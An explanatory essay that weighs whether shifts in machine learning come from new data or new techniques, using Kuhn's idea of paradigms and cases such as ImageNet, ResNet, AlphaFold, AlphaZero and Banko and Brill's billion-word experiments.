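# Do paradigm shifts in machine learning come from new data or new techniques?

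## Kuhn's idea of a paradigm and the ingredients of a machine learning system

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples, rather than following handwritten rules as older programs did. The field has changed direction sharply several times, and researchers disagree about why. They argue most about the 2012 case, when a neural network called AlexNet won the annual ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin and computer vision researchers adopted similar networks. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical units, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers.

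Some researchers credit data. Neural networks had existed for decades, and in their view lacked only enough labelled pictures, which the ImageNet database supplied with its more than 14 million images. Others credit technique. AlexNet used a very simple function between its layers, the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) reports that many in the field regard the switch to ReLU as essential to the revival of neural networks. A third group credits compute, the amount of arithmetic used in training, which graphics chips (GPUs) had made practical. Researchers agree that AlexNet needed all three, but disagree about which one had been holding the field back and whether the same answer fits later changes.

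Researchers often call these changes paradigm shifts. The phrase comes from Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, who meant something much more exact by it than "big change".

### Kuhn's account of scientific change

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) described science as long periods of what he called normal science, interrupted by occasional upheavals. He was arguing against the view, which he thought people took from textbooks, that science grows by adding facts and theories one by one. In normal science, researchers build on a past achievement that their community accepts as its foundation, such as Ptolemy's astronomy or Newton's mechanics. The achievement has to be impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Kuhn compared this work to solving puzzles such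 as crosswords, because scientists expect that an answer exists and that finding it depends on skill. If a scientist fails to solve a puzzle, colleagues blame the scientist rather than the theory.

He used the word "paradigm" for these founding achievements and for much else. One sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two uses in the book. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn acknowledged the confusion and separated two meanings. The broad meaning, which he renamed the disciplinary matrix, is everything a community of specialists shares that lets its members communicate easily and agree in their judgements. It includes formulas such as *f = ma*, models such as the picture of gas molecules as tiny billiard balls, and values such as a preference for accurate numerical predictions. The narrow meaning, which he renamed the exemplar, is one item in the matrix, a concrete solved problem that students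 and researchers learn to imitate. Physics students start with problems such as the inclined plane and the conical pendulum, and Kuhn thought that working these problems teaches them things about nature that they could never learn from the formulas alone.

He considered the exemplar the deeper of the two ideas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, an exemplar suggests new puzzles, suggests ways to attack them, and provides the standard for judging a proposed solution. That last function matters a great deal in machine learning, where researchers often judge a solution by a single number on a single test. Dotan and Milli treat the 2012 ImageNet result as an exemplar of roughly this kind, a success that researchers took to mean the same approach would work on other problems.

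Normal science is disrupted by anomalies, results that the paradigm did not lead scientists to expect and that they cannot easily fit into it. Most anomalies do not threaten the paradigm. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, his theory predicted only half of the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit closest to the earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but hardly anyone took them seriously, and in 1750 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut found that the error was in the mathematics. Sometimes, though, an anomaly remains unexplained for so long, or concerns something so central to the theory, that the best people in the field start working on it and modify the theory in incompatible ways. Kuhn called this state a crisis. Even then, scientists do not abandon the paradigm until they have another to replace it. Kuhn called the replacement of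 a paradigm, in whole or in part, by an incompatible one a revolution.

Kuhn's account of oxygen shows how the parts of a paradigm fit together, and it also bears on what causes paradigm shifts. In the mid-eighteenth century, chemists thought that burning bodies gave off a substance called phlogiston. The theory explained a good deal, including why metals resemble one another more than their ores do (metals all contain phlogiston). But some metals gain weight when roasted, which is odd if they are losing something. Chemists had known this for centuries without much worry. It began to matter once they had accepted weight as the measure of quantity of matter and had learned to trap the gases that reactions produce, because they then found more and more cases. Some chemists suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. By the early 1770s, Kuhn wrote, there were nearly as many versions of the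 theory as there were chemists working on gases.

In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated red oxide of mercury and collected the gas it gave off. He took the gas for nitrous oxide, and a year later for ordinary air with less than its usual share of phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier in Paris, possibly acting on a hint from Priestley, worked with the same gas and by 1777 had concluded it was a distinct substance, one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere. He built a new theory of combustion, and with it a new chemistry, on that conclusion, which Priestley never accepted.

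Kuhn denied that the discovery of oxygen brought down the phlogiston theory. In 1772, before he had any part in the work on oxygen, Lavoisier deposited a sealed note with the French Academy recording his belief that burning bodies absorb some part of the atmosphere. He already thought the phlogiston theory was in trouble, so he was prepared to learn what the oxygen experiments showed. Priestley had the same gas but, without that preparation, could not see what Lavoisier saw.

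Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, when he noticed a coated screen glowing unexpectedly some way from his shielded cathode-ray tube. No accepted theory ruled such rays out, and for at least a decade they played no obvious part in any upheaval of theory. Yet Lord Kelvin first called them a hoax, and others were badly shaken, because laboratories all over Europe had the same equipment and must have been producing the rays without knowing it. Physicists had to shield their apparatus with lead and repeat finished work. Kuhn therefore counted X-rays as a small revolution for people who studied radiation and cathode rays, but not for astronomers, who could simply add them to what was already known.

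Kuhn gave unexpected discoveries of this sort one chapter and new theories the next. He argued that discoveries do change paradigms, but that no single discovery was by itself responsible for the largest shifts, those of Copernicus, Newton, Lavoisier and Einstein, which came with new theories. He did not think the line between discovery and theory was sharp, and he discussed oxygen in both chapters. Data and technique in machine learning correspond only loosely to discovery and theory. A training dataset is rarely a surprise about nature, because people assemble it on purpose, usually with a use already in mind. As with oxygen, though, a new ingredient can be indispensable to a revolution without causing it.

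The last of Kuhn's terms, and the most disputed, is incommensurability. The word comes from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square have no common measure because no unit divides both exactly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* explains. Kuhn meant that rival paradigms lack a fully shared measure. They can differ in their standards for judging theories. The phlogiston theory offered an explanation of why metals are alike, and Lavoisier's chemistry did not, but for much of the nineteenth century chemists stopped faulting theories for failing to explain such qualities. The two sides could not settle their argument by counting solved problems because they disagreed about which problems counted. The same word can also have different meanings in rival paradigms. Newton's "mass" is constant, while Einstein's can be converted into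 energy.

Critics took this to mean that scientists choose between theories irrationally. Kuhn replied in the postscript that the usual reasons, such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness, do eventually decide the matter for the group, but that reasonable people weigh them differently, so no proof can force the choice. He also clarified that a crisis usually precedes a revolution but does not have to, and that the crisis may come from outside, as when one specialty adopts an instrument that another developed. He added that a revolution can be small, affecting a community of fewer than twenty-five people.

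All of Kuhn's cases come from the natural sciences. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he saw no such pattern in the social sciences or the humanities, though scholars in many other fields have borrowed his ideas. Machine learning is partly engineering, and Dotan and Milli point out that a family of models, unlike a paradigm in physics, does not obviously consist of theories.

### How a model learns

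A machine learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means finding good values for them. For example, a simple model might predict the price of a house by multiplying its size by one parameter, *w*. Suppose *w* starts at 2 and the first training example is a house of size 2 and price 6. The model predicts 4, which is too low by 2, and squaring the difference gives an error of 4. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is −8, which means the error falls as *w* rises. The training program moves *w* in the opposite direction to the slope, by a small fraction of the slope's size. If that fraction is 0.05, *w* rises by 0.4 to 2.4, the prediction becomes 4.8, and the error drops to 1.44. The program then repeats the process with the next example.

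Large models learn in essentially this way, but with billions of parameters. In the house example, the houses and their prices are the training data. Training data may also be web pages, labelled photographs, people's ratings of a model's answers, or task environments, where a model acts and receives a score. The architecture is the shape of the formula, meaning which numbers multiply which and in how many layers. The objective is the rule that turns a prediction into a penalty. The house model used the squared miss. A language model, which predicts the next word of a text, usually gets a smaller penalty the more probability it gives the correct word. The optimiser is the method for adjusting the parameters, including the choice of 0.05. Technique is everything about how a model learns apart from its data and compute, so it includes the architecture, objective, optimiser and the rest of the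 training procedure. A recipe is a complete published set of such choices.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations the whole process uses. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. A bigger model needs more operations for each example, and more examples mean more rounds of adjustment, so compute tends to grow with both. This makes the three ingredients harder to separate than they appear in the dispute, since doubling the training data and changing nothing else usually doubles the compute as well.

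To find out whether training worked, researchers measure the model's average prediction error, called its loss, on text or images it has not seen. A lower loss is better. The test examples must be new to the model because a large enough model can memorise its training examples and still fail on others.

Selecting, filtering and mixing existing data is called curation, and it belongs on the data side because it changes the examples a model learns from. A filter that removes junk from a set of web pages is therefore a change in data, even though it is an algorithm and its inventor might well call it a technique.

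The ingredients also don't act independently. Dotan and Milli describe two hypothetical models that both improve with more data. One performs better when data are scarce, and the other when data are plentiful. Neural networks generally behave like the second model, while older methods such as support vector machines, which sort examples by drawing the widest possible boundary between categories, can often do better on small datasets. The same comparison works with compute in place of data. When datasets were small, a researcher who compared the two methods fairly would have been right to pick the older one. A few years later, with larger datasets, the same choice would have been wrong even though neither technique had changed. One could therefore argue that either data or technique caused the switch.

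### The two jobs of a dataset

"ImageNet" was both a database of labelled pictures for models to learn from and a competition, held every year from 2010 to 2017, in which teams trained models for the same task. The competition was a benchmark, meaning that the organisers compared models using a fixed test set and score, so it defined the problem and what would count as progress on it.

ImageNet provided both training data and a contest for comparing methods, and either could have existed without the other. If the images had been released without a contest, researchers would have had plenty to train on but no agreed way to show that one approach beat another. A contest with only a few thousand training images would have let them compare approaches, but a large neural network probably would not have won. So the claim that ImageNet caused the change of 2012 could mean that the data caused it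 or that the contest did. Evidence for one, such as an experiment showing that networks improve steadily with more labelled images, does little to support the other.

Dotan and Milli go further on benchmarks, arguing that the 2012 result moved people not only to neural networks but also towards judging every kind of model in settings with abundant data and compute, where neural networks do best. Their argument is historical and conceptual, and they do not measure how strong the effect was. If they are right, the success of neural networks helped to set the terms on which people later compared them with rival approaches. This is close to Kuhn's point that each side argues for its paradigm from within that paradigm.

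### Compute-equivalent gain

Comparing a better dataset with a better optimiser requires a common unit, and researchers have mostly settled on compute. Suppose an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 25. The new method's compute-equivalent gain, sometimes called a compute multiplier, is 100 divided by 25, or 4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, explains this with a graph of capability against training compute. An improvement moves the whole curve to the left, and the size of the move is the gain. The vertical gap between the curves shows how much capability improves at the same compute. A laboratory that still uses 100 units gets a model as good as the old method would have produced with 400, provided the gain holds at that scale.

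The gain may not be constant. If the two methods need 100 and 25 units of compute to reach one loss, but 1,000 and 100 units to reach a lower one, the gain grows from 4 times to 10 times, so a single figure for it is misleading without the amount of compute.

The definition covers gains from data as well as from technique. If the architecture, objective and optimiser stay the same, but training on a well-filtered set of web pages instead of a raw one cuts the compute needed for the same loss from 100 units to 25, the gain is again 4. Epoch AI's examples include both rotary embeddings, a way of representing the positions of words in a text, and the filtering of training data. A large measured gain therefore cannot settle the dispute between data and technique unless researchers hold one fixed while changing the other.

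A compute-equivalent gain is defined only when both methods aim at the same target, either the same loss on the same unseen text or the same score on the same benchmark. Even then, a data filter may help partly by making the training text resemble the test, in which case some of the gain is specific to that test. When a community adopts a new benchmark because it has come to care about a different problem, the old and new methods no longer share a target, and the gain between them has no definite value until somebody chooses one. A dataset used for training can therefore produce a compute-equivalent gain, while a dataset adopted as a new benchmark changes what people are measuring.

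### Two questions

What caused a change and whether the change was a paradigm shift are separate questions. Identifying the cause involves estimating whether the results would have come anyway if the data had been there without the technique, and how much later. Training experiments and compute-equivalent gains can help answer this first question. The change was a paradigm shift if a community gave up one set of model solutions and standards for another that was incompatible with it. The evidence for this is in what researchers worked on, what they taught, and what they accepted as a solution.

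In Kuhn's history, a paradigm can change without an immediate gain in accuracy, and real discoveries can leave a paradigm unchanged. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's when he published it and brought no direct improvement in the calendar, yet it began one of the great scientific revolutions. When nineteenth-century chemists found new elements to fill the gaps in the periodic table, their discoveries were normal science, because they knew from the table where to look. Likewise, a new machine learning dataset might cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of a hundred without changing any researcher's idea of a good problem, while a technique with a modest gain at first might change what researchers think they are doing.

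## Historical cases: what had to exist before each breakthrough

One way to look for the cause of a breakthrough is to list what it needed and find out when each item became available. If the algorithm was published decades earlier and the dataset was new, the lack of that dataset probably delayed the breakthrough. Two writers have used this method to argue that breakthroughs come from new data. Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, applied it to artificial intelligence as a whole in *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge). Jack Morris, an AI researcher, applied it to language models in *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* (Freethink, 2025).

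### Wissner-Gross's six breakthroughs

Wissner-Gross took six well-publicised advances and worked out how old the key algorithm and the key dataset were when each one happened.

| Breakthrough | Key algorithm | Age in years | Key dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states | 10 | Recordings of people reading *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
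| IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout, a way of searching through possible moves | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese to English translation, 2005 | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web and news pages | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, which combines several specialised models | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg and similar sites | 1 |
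| Google's GoogLeNet comes close to human accuracy at naming objects in photographs, 2014 | Convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across an image | 25 | ImageNet, about 1.5 million labelled images | 4 |
| Google DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, more than 50 games | 2 |

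Across the six cases, the algorithms averaged about 18 years old (109 years in total) and the datasets about 2.7 years old (16 in total), so the algorithms were nearly seven times as old on average. Wissner-Gross, working from rounded figures, put the ratio at about six.

He concluded that datasets might have been the limiting factor. He thought useful algorithms often go unnoticed in the literature until someone has a good enough dataset to show their value, and that researchers neglect datasets because funding and careers depend more on algorithms. He also thought people might already have the algorithms and hardware for machines to write long creative works and pass standardised exams within a few years, given the right training data. Language models have since done both, but they used the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, after he wrote, and far more compute than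 anyone was using in 2015. He needed to establish whether the older algorithms could have done both with the same data.

### Problems with the dates

Wissner-Gross dated algorithms by their earliest ancestor and datasets by their latest version. In five of the six cases (all but Deep Blue), he said the system used "a variant of" the old algorithm, and the variant was much younger. GoogLeNet's design was new in 2014. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the contest organisers' account, its extra layers for compressing information let the team make the network deeper and wider. DeepMind's version of Q-learning, which used a deep neural network, dated from 2013. He counted Watson's documents as one year old because IBM had updated them the year before, although Wikipedia had existed since 2001.

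Changing only these three ages, to 0 and 2 years for the two algorithms and 10 years for Watson's documents, lowers the algorithm average to 10.5 years and raises the dataset average to about 4.2. The datasets are still younger, but by a factor of 2.5 instead of 7. A motivated reader could close the rest of the gap, or widen it again, by redating the other rows.

Wissner-Gross also looked only at successes. To test whether new datasets set off breakthroughs, one would have to count how many of the period's large datasets led to anything within a few years. Some advances could not have come before their datasets. DeepMind's program matched people on the games of the Arcade Learning Environment, a result nobody could have reported before that collection existed. GoogLeNet's near-human accuracy was likewise a score on ImageNet. When an advance is defined as a high score on a dataset, the dataset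 will tend to look new at the time of the advance, because a popular benchmark attracts strong entries within a few years or people move on to another.

The table omits hardware. IBM's engineers designed hundreds of special chess chips for Deep Blue, which used them to examine more than a hundred million positions a second. The grandmaster games, which the machine consulted mainly in the opening, are unlikely to have helped it more than those chips did. All six systems ran on fairly recent computers, so a column for hardware age would probably have shown figures about as low as those for the datasets. The same argument would then have favoured compute at least as strongly as data.

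The Atari case raises a different problem because its data came from a simulator. The Arcade Learning Environment runs old console games so that a program can play them. Task environments count as training data, but a simulator doesn't come with a fixed number of examples. The program produces them by playing, and it can produce as many as its owner will pay to compute. Calling the simulator a two-year-old dataset credits data with something that compute and the learning procedure also produced.

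### Morris's four breakthroughs

Morris counted four breakthroughs on the way to today's language models. The first was AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest. The second was the transformer in 2017, an architecture in which each word of a text can draw directly on the others. It led to Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018. The third was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Morris dated this to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. The fourth was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

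Morris thought that none of the underlying methods was new. He traced the objective used to train language models to the mathematician Claude Shannon in the 1940s, and the reinforcement learning behind the two most recent breakthroughs to work published in 1992. He argued that each breakthrough was new because it used a source of training data that no one had used at scale before: ImageNet for AlexNet, the text of the web for the transformer, people's judgements of good writing for human feedback, and verifiers, such as compilers and calculators, for reasoning models.

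He also claimed that without AlexNet, another architecture might have come along to learn from ImageNet. Without the transformer, he said, researchers might have settled on LSTMs (older networks that read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward) or another design. As evidence, he cited a state-space model, a rival to the transformer that performed about equally well on the same data after roughly a year of adjustment.

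The pairing of the transformer with web text is the weakest of the four. Google's 2005 translation system, the third row of Wissner-Gross's table, had already used 1.8 trillion tokens from web and news pages, twelve years before the transformer. Even if translation was a narrow use of that text, the transformer was responsible for how much more a model could get out of it after 2017. The two early models Morris names also didn't depend on the web at large. Google trained BERT on books and Wikipedia, and OpenAI trained the first GPT on books, so the transformer first succeeded on text that had been available for years. OpenAI moved to a large collection of web pages with GPT-2 in 2019. Morris's own statement that transformers "unlocked" training on the internet suggests that the technique made a difference.

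His date for human feedback is too late, though he gave it only to the best of his knowledge. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari players by having people choose between pairs of short video clips. By 2020 OpenAI was using similar comparisons to train a language model to write summaries. People have always been able to judge writing, but developers need a large set of judgements about a model's own answers. Nobody could collect those until there were models worth judging and a method for learning from the results, so the data were produced for the technique. Similarly, compilers and calculators existed decades before the reasoning models that learn from them.

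The claim about substitutes is stronger, at least for AlexNet. In 2011 a Swiss group that included Dan Cireșan and Jürgen Schmidhuber was already winning image-recognition contests with convolutional networks trained on GPUs, so somebody would probably have done well on ImageNet soon enough without AlexNet. But the substitute would have been another deep convolutional network trained on GPUs. The example therefore supports the view that AlexNet was replaceable, but not that its kind of technique was. Morris also applied the test only to techniques. If the ImageNet team had never collected its pictures, another group might well have collected a similar set, since photographs were plentiful online and labelling them mainly took money and organisation. Asking whether somebody else would have done it makes almost any single contribution look dispensable, including a dataset.

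### ImageNet, with the data held still

The strongest historical evidence for new techniques comes from the ImageNet challenge, which both essays use as evidence for data. Every team could train on the same roughly 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses at the label of each test image, and its error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

| Year | Winner | Error |
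|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and university partners, with hand-designed image features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe, with hand-designed image features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The figures up to 2014 come from the organisers' account, and those for 2015 to 2017 come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers retired the task in 2017. A trained person gets about 5 percent wrong.

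The organisers changed some of the categories until 2012, so the 2011 and 2012 error rates are not exactly comparable, and it is better to compare entries from 2012 alone. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used hand-designed features and simple classifiers, had the same images as AlexNet and got 26.2 percent wrong, almost ten points more. AlexNet's team also submitted entries trained on a larger release of ImageNet, which got 15.3 percent wrong. That year, the extra images reduced the error by about one point and the change of method reduced it by about ten. A larger network might have gained more from the extra images, so the one-point gain is not a general measure of how much more data helps.

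AlexNet needed both a great many images and a new technique. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes a network with 60 million parameters, about fifty for every training image. A network that large can easily memorise its examples. Although the team had the largest labelled collection of its kind, they still had to invent dropout to counteract this. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them.

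Other teams quickly followed. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks. After that, performance depended on how well people could build these networks, and the main obstacle was making them deeper.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) showed that very deep networks did worse than shallower ones even on the images they had trained on, which rules out memorisation as the explanation. Settings at least as good as the shallower network's certainly existed, because the extra layers could pass their input along unchanged, but the training procedure failed to find them. The paper's solution was a shortcut that adds the input of each small block of layers to its output. A block then has to learn only the change it should make to its input, and if no change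 is useful, it can easily learn to output zero.

They tested this on the 2012 images, counting a picture as wrong if the network's top guess was wrong. Without shortcuts, going from 18 layers to 34 raised the error from 27.94 to 28.54 percent. With shortcuts, it lowered the error from 27.88 to 25.03 percent. The two 34-layer networks had the same number of parameters and did almost the same amount of arithmetic per image, so neither data nor compute can explain the 3.5-point difference between them. The winning 2015 entry combined several networks of this type, some of them much deeper.

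Compute also grew from 2010 to 2017, but not steadily, and the table doesn't separate its effect from that of technique. The deepest of the 2015 networks, with 152 layers, needed 11.3 billion operations to process an image, while VGG-19, a leading network from 2014, needed 19.6 billion and made more errors.

Morris wrote that no amount of clever training can get past the limit of what a dataset contains. Some such limit must exist, but the 2010 winner, with an error of 28.2 percent, was far from it, since later teams removed more than nine-tenths of that error with the same amount of training data. Wissner-Gross counted GoogLeNet as a breakthrough that followed its dataset by only four years. During those years researchers replaced one family of methods with another and then greatly improved the new one, so the interval also reflects how long the technique took to develop.

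The contest can't measure how much the images contributed because it kept them the same. Progress will seem to come entirely from technique in any contest with fixed training data, and from data in any comparison that changes only the dataset.

### AlphaFold and one percent of the structures

Protein structure prediction is an unusually good test because researchers had collected the main dataset long before they solved the problem. A protein is a chain of chemical units that folds into a particular shape. Measuring the shape of one protein can take about a year and cost around $100,000. For about fifty years, scientists have deposited the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held about 140,000 structures when Google DeepMind was developing AlphaFold 2. Every two years, groups test their prediction methods on proteins whose shapes other labs have measured but not yet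 published. AlphaFold 1 did best in 2018, and AlphaFold 2's error in 2020 was about a third of the next-best group's.

John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, has been blunt about where the improvement came from. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), an interview, he said that AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2 had used "the exact same data". Jumper, in *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, a talk to startup founders in 2025, listed data, compute and research as the three ingredients of any machine learning project and complained that people tell too many stories about data and compute. Everyone had the same structures, he said, and the compute for the final model, 128 of Google's AI processor cores for two weeks, was within reach of a university. (He added that the failed ideas along the way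 had used most of the compute.)

It is safer to say that AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2 drew their structures from the same archive than that they used "the exact same data". In his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, Jumper (2024) described how the team trained a model on known structures, used it to predict the structures of other proteins, and then added the predictions it was most confident about to the training data. These were new training examples, though the team made them with its own technique instead of collecting them. He also listed metagenomic data, genetic sequences from mixed samples such as seawater or soil, among the many things that helped. The size of AlphaFold 1's training set is unclear. *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies* gives 29,427 structures after the team filtered out close relatives, while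 another group gives more than 100,000 chains.

The most striking evidence on Jumper's AlphaFold 2 comes from outside researchers. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt AlphaFold 2 so that anyone could train it and confirmed that their version was as accurate as the original. They then trained it on random samples of 1,000 to 17,000 protein chains with known structures, without the extra predicted structures. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well the distances between neighbouring parts of the protein matched the real ones.

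The version trained on 10,000 chains, about 7.6 percent of the total, scored more than 0.81, while the version trained on the full set peaked at 0.83 after longer training. The version trained on 1,000 chains, or 0.76 percent, scored 0.64. AlphaFold 1 had a median score of 0.62 in the 2018 assessment. Jumper concluded that the research behind AlphaFold 2 was worth a hundredfold increase in data.

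The figure has several caveats. The two scores come from different sets of test proteins, so a 0.02 difference means little. A model trained so briefly also fails to learn rarer features of protein structure, which the score hardly reflects. And the researchers cut only the number of structures. The small models still had the sequences of many related proteins, which AlphaFold 2 uses when it makes a prediction and whose patterns of variation carry a good deal of information about the shape.

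The variety of the examples mattered as well as their number. Ahdritz and colleagues found that a model trained on about 6,400 protein chains from only a tenth of the known fold types did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random.

Like a compute-equivalent gain, the hundredfold figure holds only at one target, AlphaFold 1's level of accuracy. If AlphaFold 1 could not have reached 0.83 with any number of structures, the gain at that target would be unlimited.

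The same scores can also support the case for data. AlphaFold 1's technique scored 0.62 with all the structures. AlphaFold 2's technique scored 0.64 when trained on 1,000 chains, under 1 percent of the structures, and 0.83 with all of them. Better technique thus added about 0.21 to AlphaFold 1's score, and the remaining structures added about 0.19 to a score of 0.64 that would have been of little use to a biologist. These figures are rough because the tests and the lengths of training differed, but they are close enough that it is hard to credit either technique or data with most of the improvement.

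AlphaFold 2's success is also hard to explain by one famous technique. Jumper compared the improvement to hitting eighteen doubles in baseball rather than one or two home runs. He said in his 2025 talk that replacing the convolutional networks of earlier systems with a plain transformer would have made almost no difference. In the interview he put the improvement over AlphaFold 1 at about 30 points on a 100-point accuracy scale, and said that removing the best-known new component, which builds the symmetries of three-dimensional space into the network, lowered accuracy by only 2 or 2.5 points. Removing two components at once could lower it by 12 or 15 points, because the team had solved many problems in two ways and the system could work with either solution.

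The dataset column is just as hard to fill in, because a dataset's age depends on whether it is dated by its creation or its last update. The Protein Data Bank was about fifty years old in 2020, so dating it by its creation would make AlphaFold 2 a clear case of a new technique applied to old data. But Wissner-Gross dated Watson's documents by their last update. Laboratories add about 12,000 structures to the Protein Data Bank every year, so by his rule it would always be new.

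### Games without human examples

DeepMind's game-playing programs are the clearest case of a breakthrough that didn't need a collected dataset. Go was much harder for computers than chess because nobody could write down good rules for judging a position. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, instead learned from databases of human games and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, published the following year, used no human games and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, the next program, AlphaZero, was slightly stronger still and used a single architecture for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

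The program starts with the rules of the game and random play, and improves by playing whole games against itself. At each position, a neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The program uses those estimates to search possible continuations, and the search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to what the search found and to who actually won. The improved network makes the next round of search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

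In chess, AlphaZero searched far less than conventional programs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program it defeated, examined about 70 million. But DeepMind first had to run thousands of its own AI chips to generate AlphaZero's training games.

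In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue had a library of 700,000 grandmaster games, the dataset in the second row of Wissner-Gross's table. Twenty years later, AlphaZero was much stronger without any such library. This shows that the need for a dataset can depend on the technique, though Deep Blue may have needed its library given the methods of the time.

Supporters of the data view could reasonably count the rules of chess as a kind of training data, because they are a task environment. By the same reasoning, Wissner-Gross could count the Atari simulator. But chess has had its modern rules for centuries, so counting them would give AlphaZero one of the oldest datasets in the field and greatly raise the average age of his datasets. If simulators don't count, his Atari row has no dataset.

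A game has exact rules and a definite winner, so a program can generate as many perfectly scored examples as the available computing power allows. Few problems are like this. No such procedure exists for producing the shapes of unknown proteins or the text people have written on the web.

### The last ingredient to arrive

A breakthrough that needs several ingredients can happen only after the last of them has arrived. Accurate dates for each ingredient identify the last one to arrive, which is useful to anyone deciding what to work on at the time, but they don't show how much each one contributed. Suppose Google had published the transformer in 1995 and the web had appeared only in 2017. A model trained in 2020 could have had the same architecture, text and accuracy, but a writer relying on the dates would have credited the breakthrough to data.

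The order of arrival depends on what one counts as an ingredient. In Souza, Geuna and Rodriguez's (2024) account of neural networks in general, the ideas came first, in the second half of the twentieth century, computing power later stopped being the main obstacle, and data arrived last, when open labelled datasets allowed researchers to develop the ideas fully. For AlexNet, convolutional networks dated from the 1980s, GPUs had become practical for this kind of work in the late 2000s, and the ImageNet contest began in 2010. Technique therefore came last, in 2012, if dropout was essential, but data came last if dropout was merely helpful. Dates alone cannot settle this, because one would have to train the network without dropout and see whether it still won by a wide margin.

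Morris also made a forecast, which avoids one weakness of both essays because he couldn't choose the case after seeing how it turned out. He expected the next breakthrough to come from a new source of data, perhaps YouTube, where people upload about 500 hours of video a minute, or robot sensors. He also allowed for sources that researchers already use but "haven't properly harnessed yet". This makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, because a new architecture that learned far more from existing web text would count as a success for data.

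## Experiments that add data and keep the technique

The ImageNet contest held the training images fixed and let the methods vary. Researchers have also done the reverse, training one method on more and more data and plotting how its error falls, in a graph called a learning curve. The curve shows how much extra data helps that method. It can't show whether data or technique matters more, because it doesn't show how a better method would have done with the same examples.

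### A billion words of English

Banko and Brill wanted to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft (*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, 2001). Before designing a new algorithm, they tried training the existing ones on much more text.

Banko and Brill worked on choosing between words that people confuse, such as *then* and *than* or *weather* and *whether*. Training data for this task is easy to get because the printed word in well-edited text is almost always the right one, so a program can hide the word, predict it, and check the prediction against the original. Earlier studies had used less than a million words. Banko and Brill collected a billion, from news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, and tested on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal* that they had kept out of the training text.

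Banko and Brill trained four existing methods on samples of up to a billion words and averaged the results over ten sets of confusable words. All four were still improving at a billion words, and each tenfold increase in text brought a roughly similar gain. Their companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, compared five methods and reported that the worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best method trained on one million.

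The companion paper doesn't support the common retelling that simple methods beat clever ones once there is enough text. The simplest of the five methods only counted which words had appeared between which neighbours. It beat every other method when it had 10 million words and they had one million. On equal data, it was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Technique therefore still mattered with a billion words, and the ranking at a million was a poor guide to the ranking at a billion. Banko and Brill drew the second conclusion themselves, and warned against trusting comparisons made on small collections.

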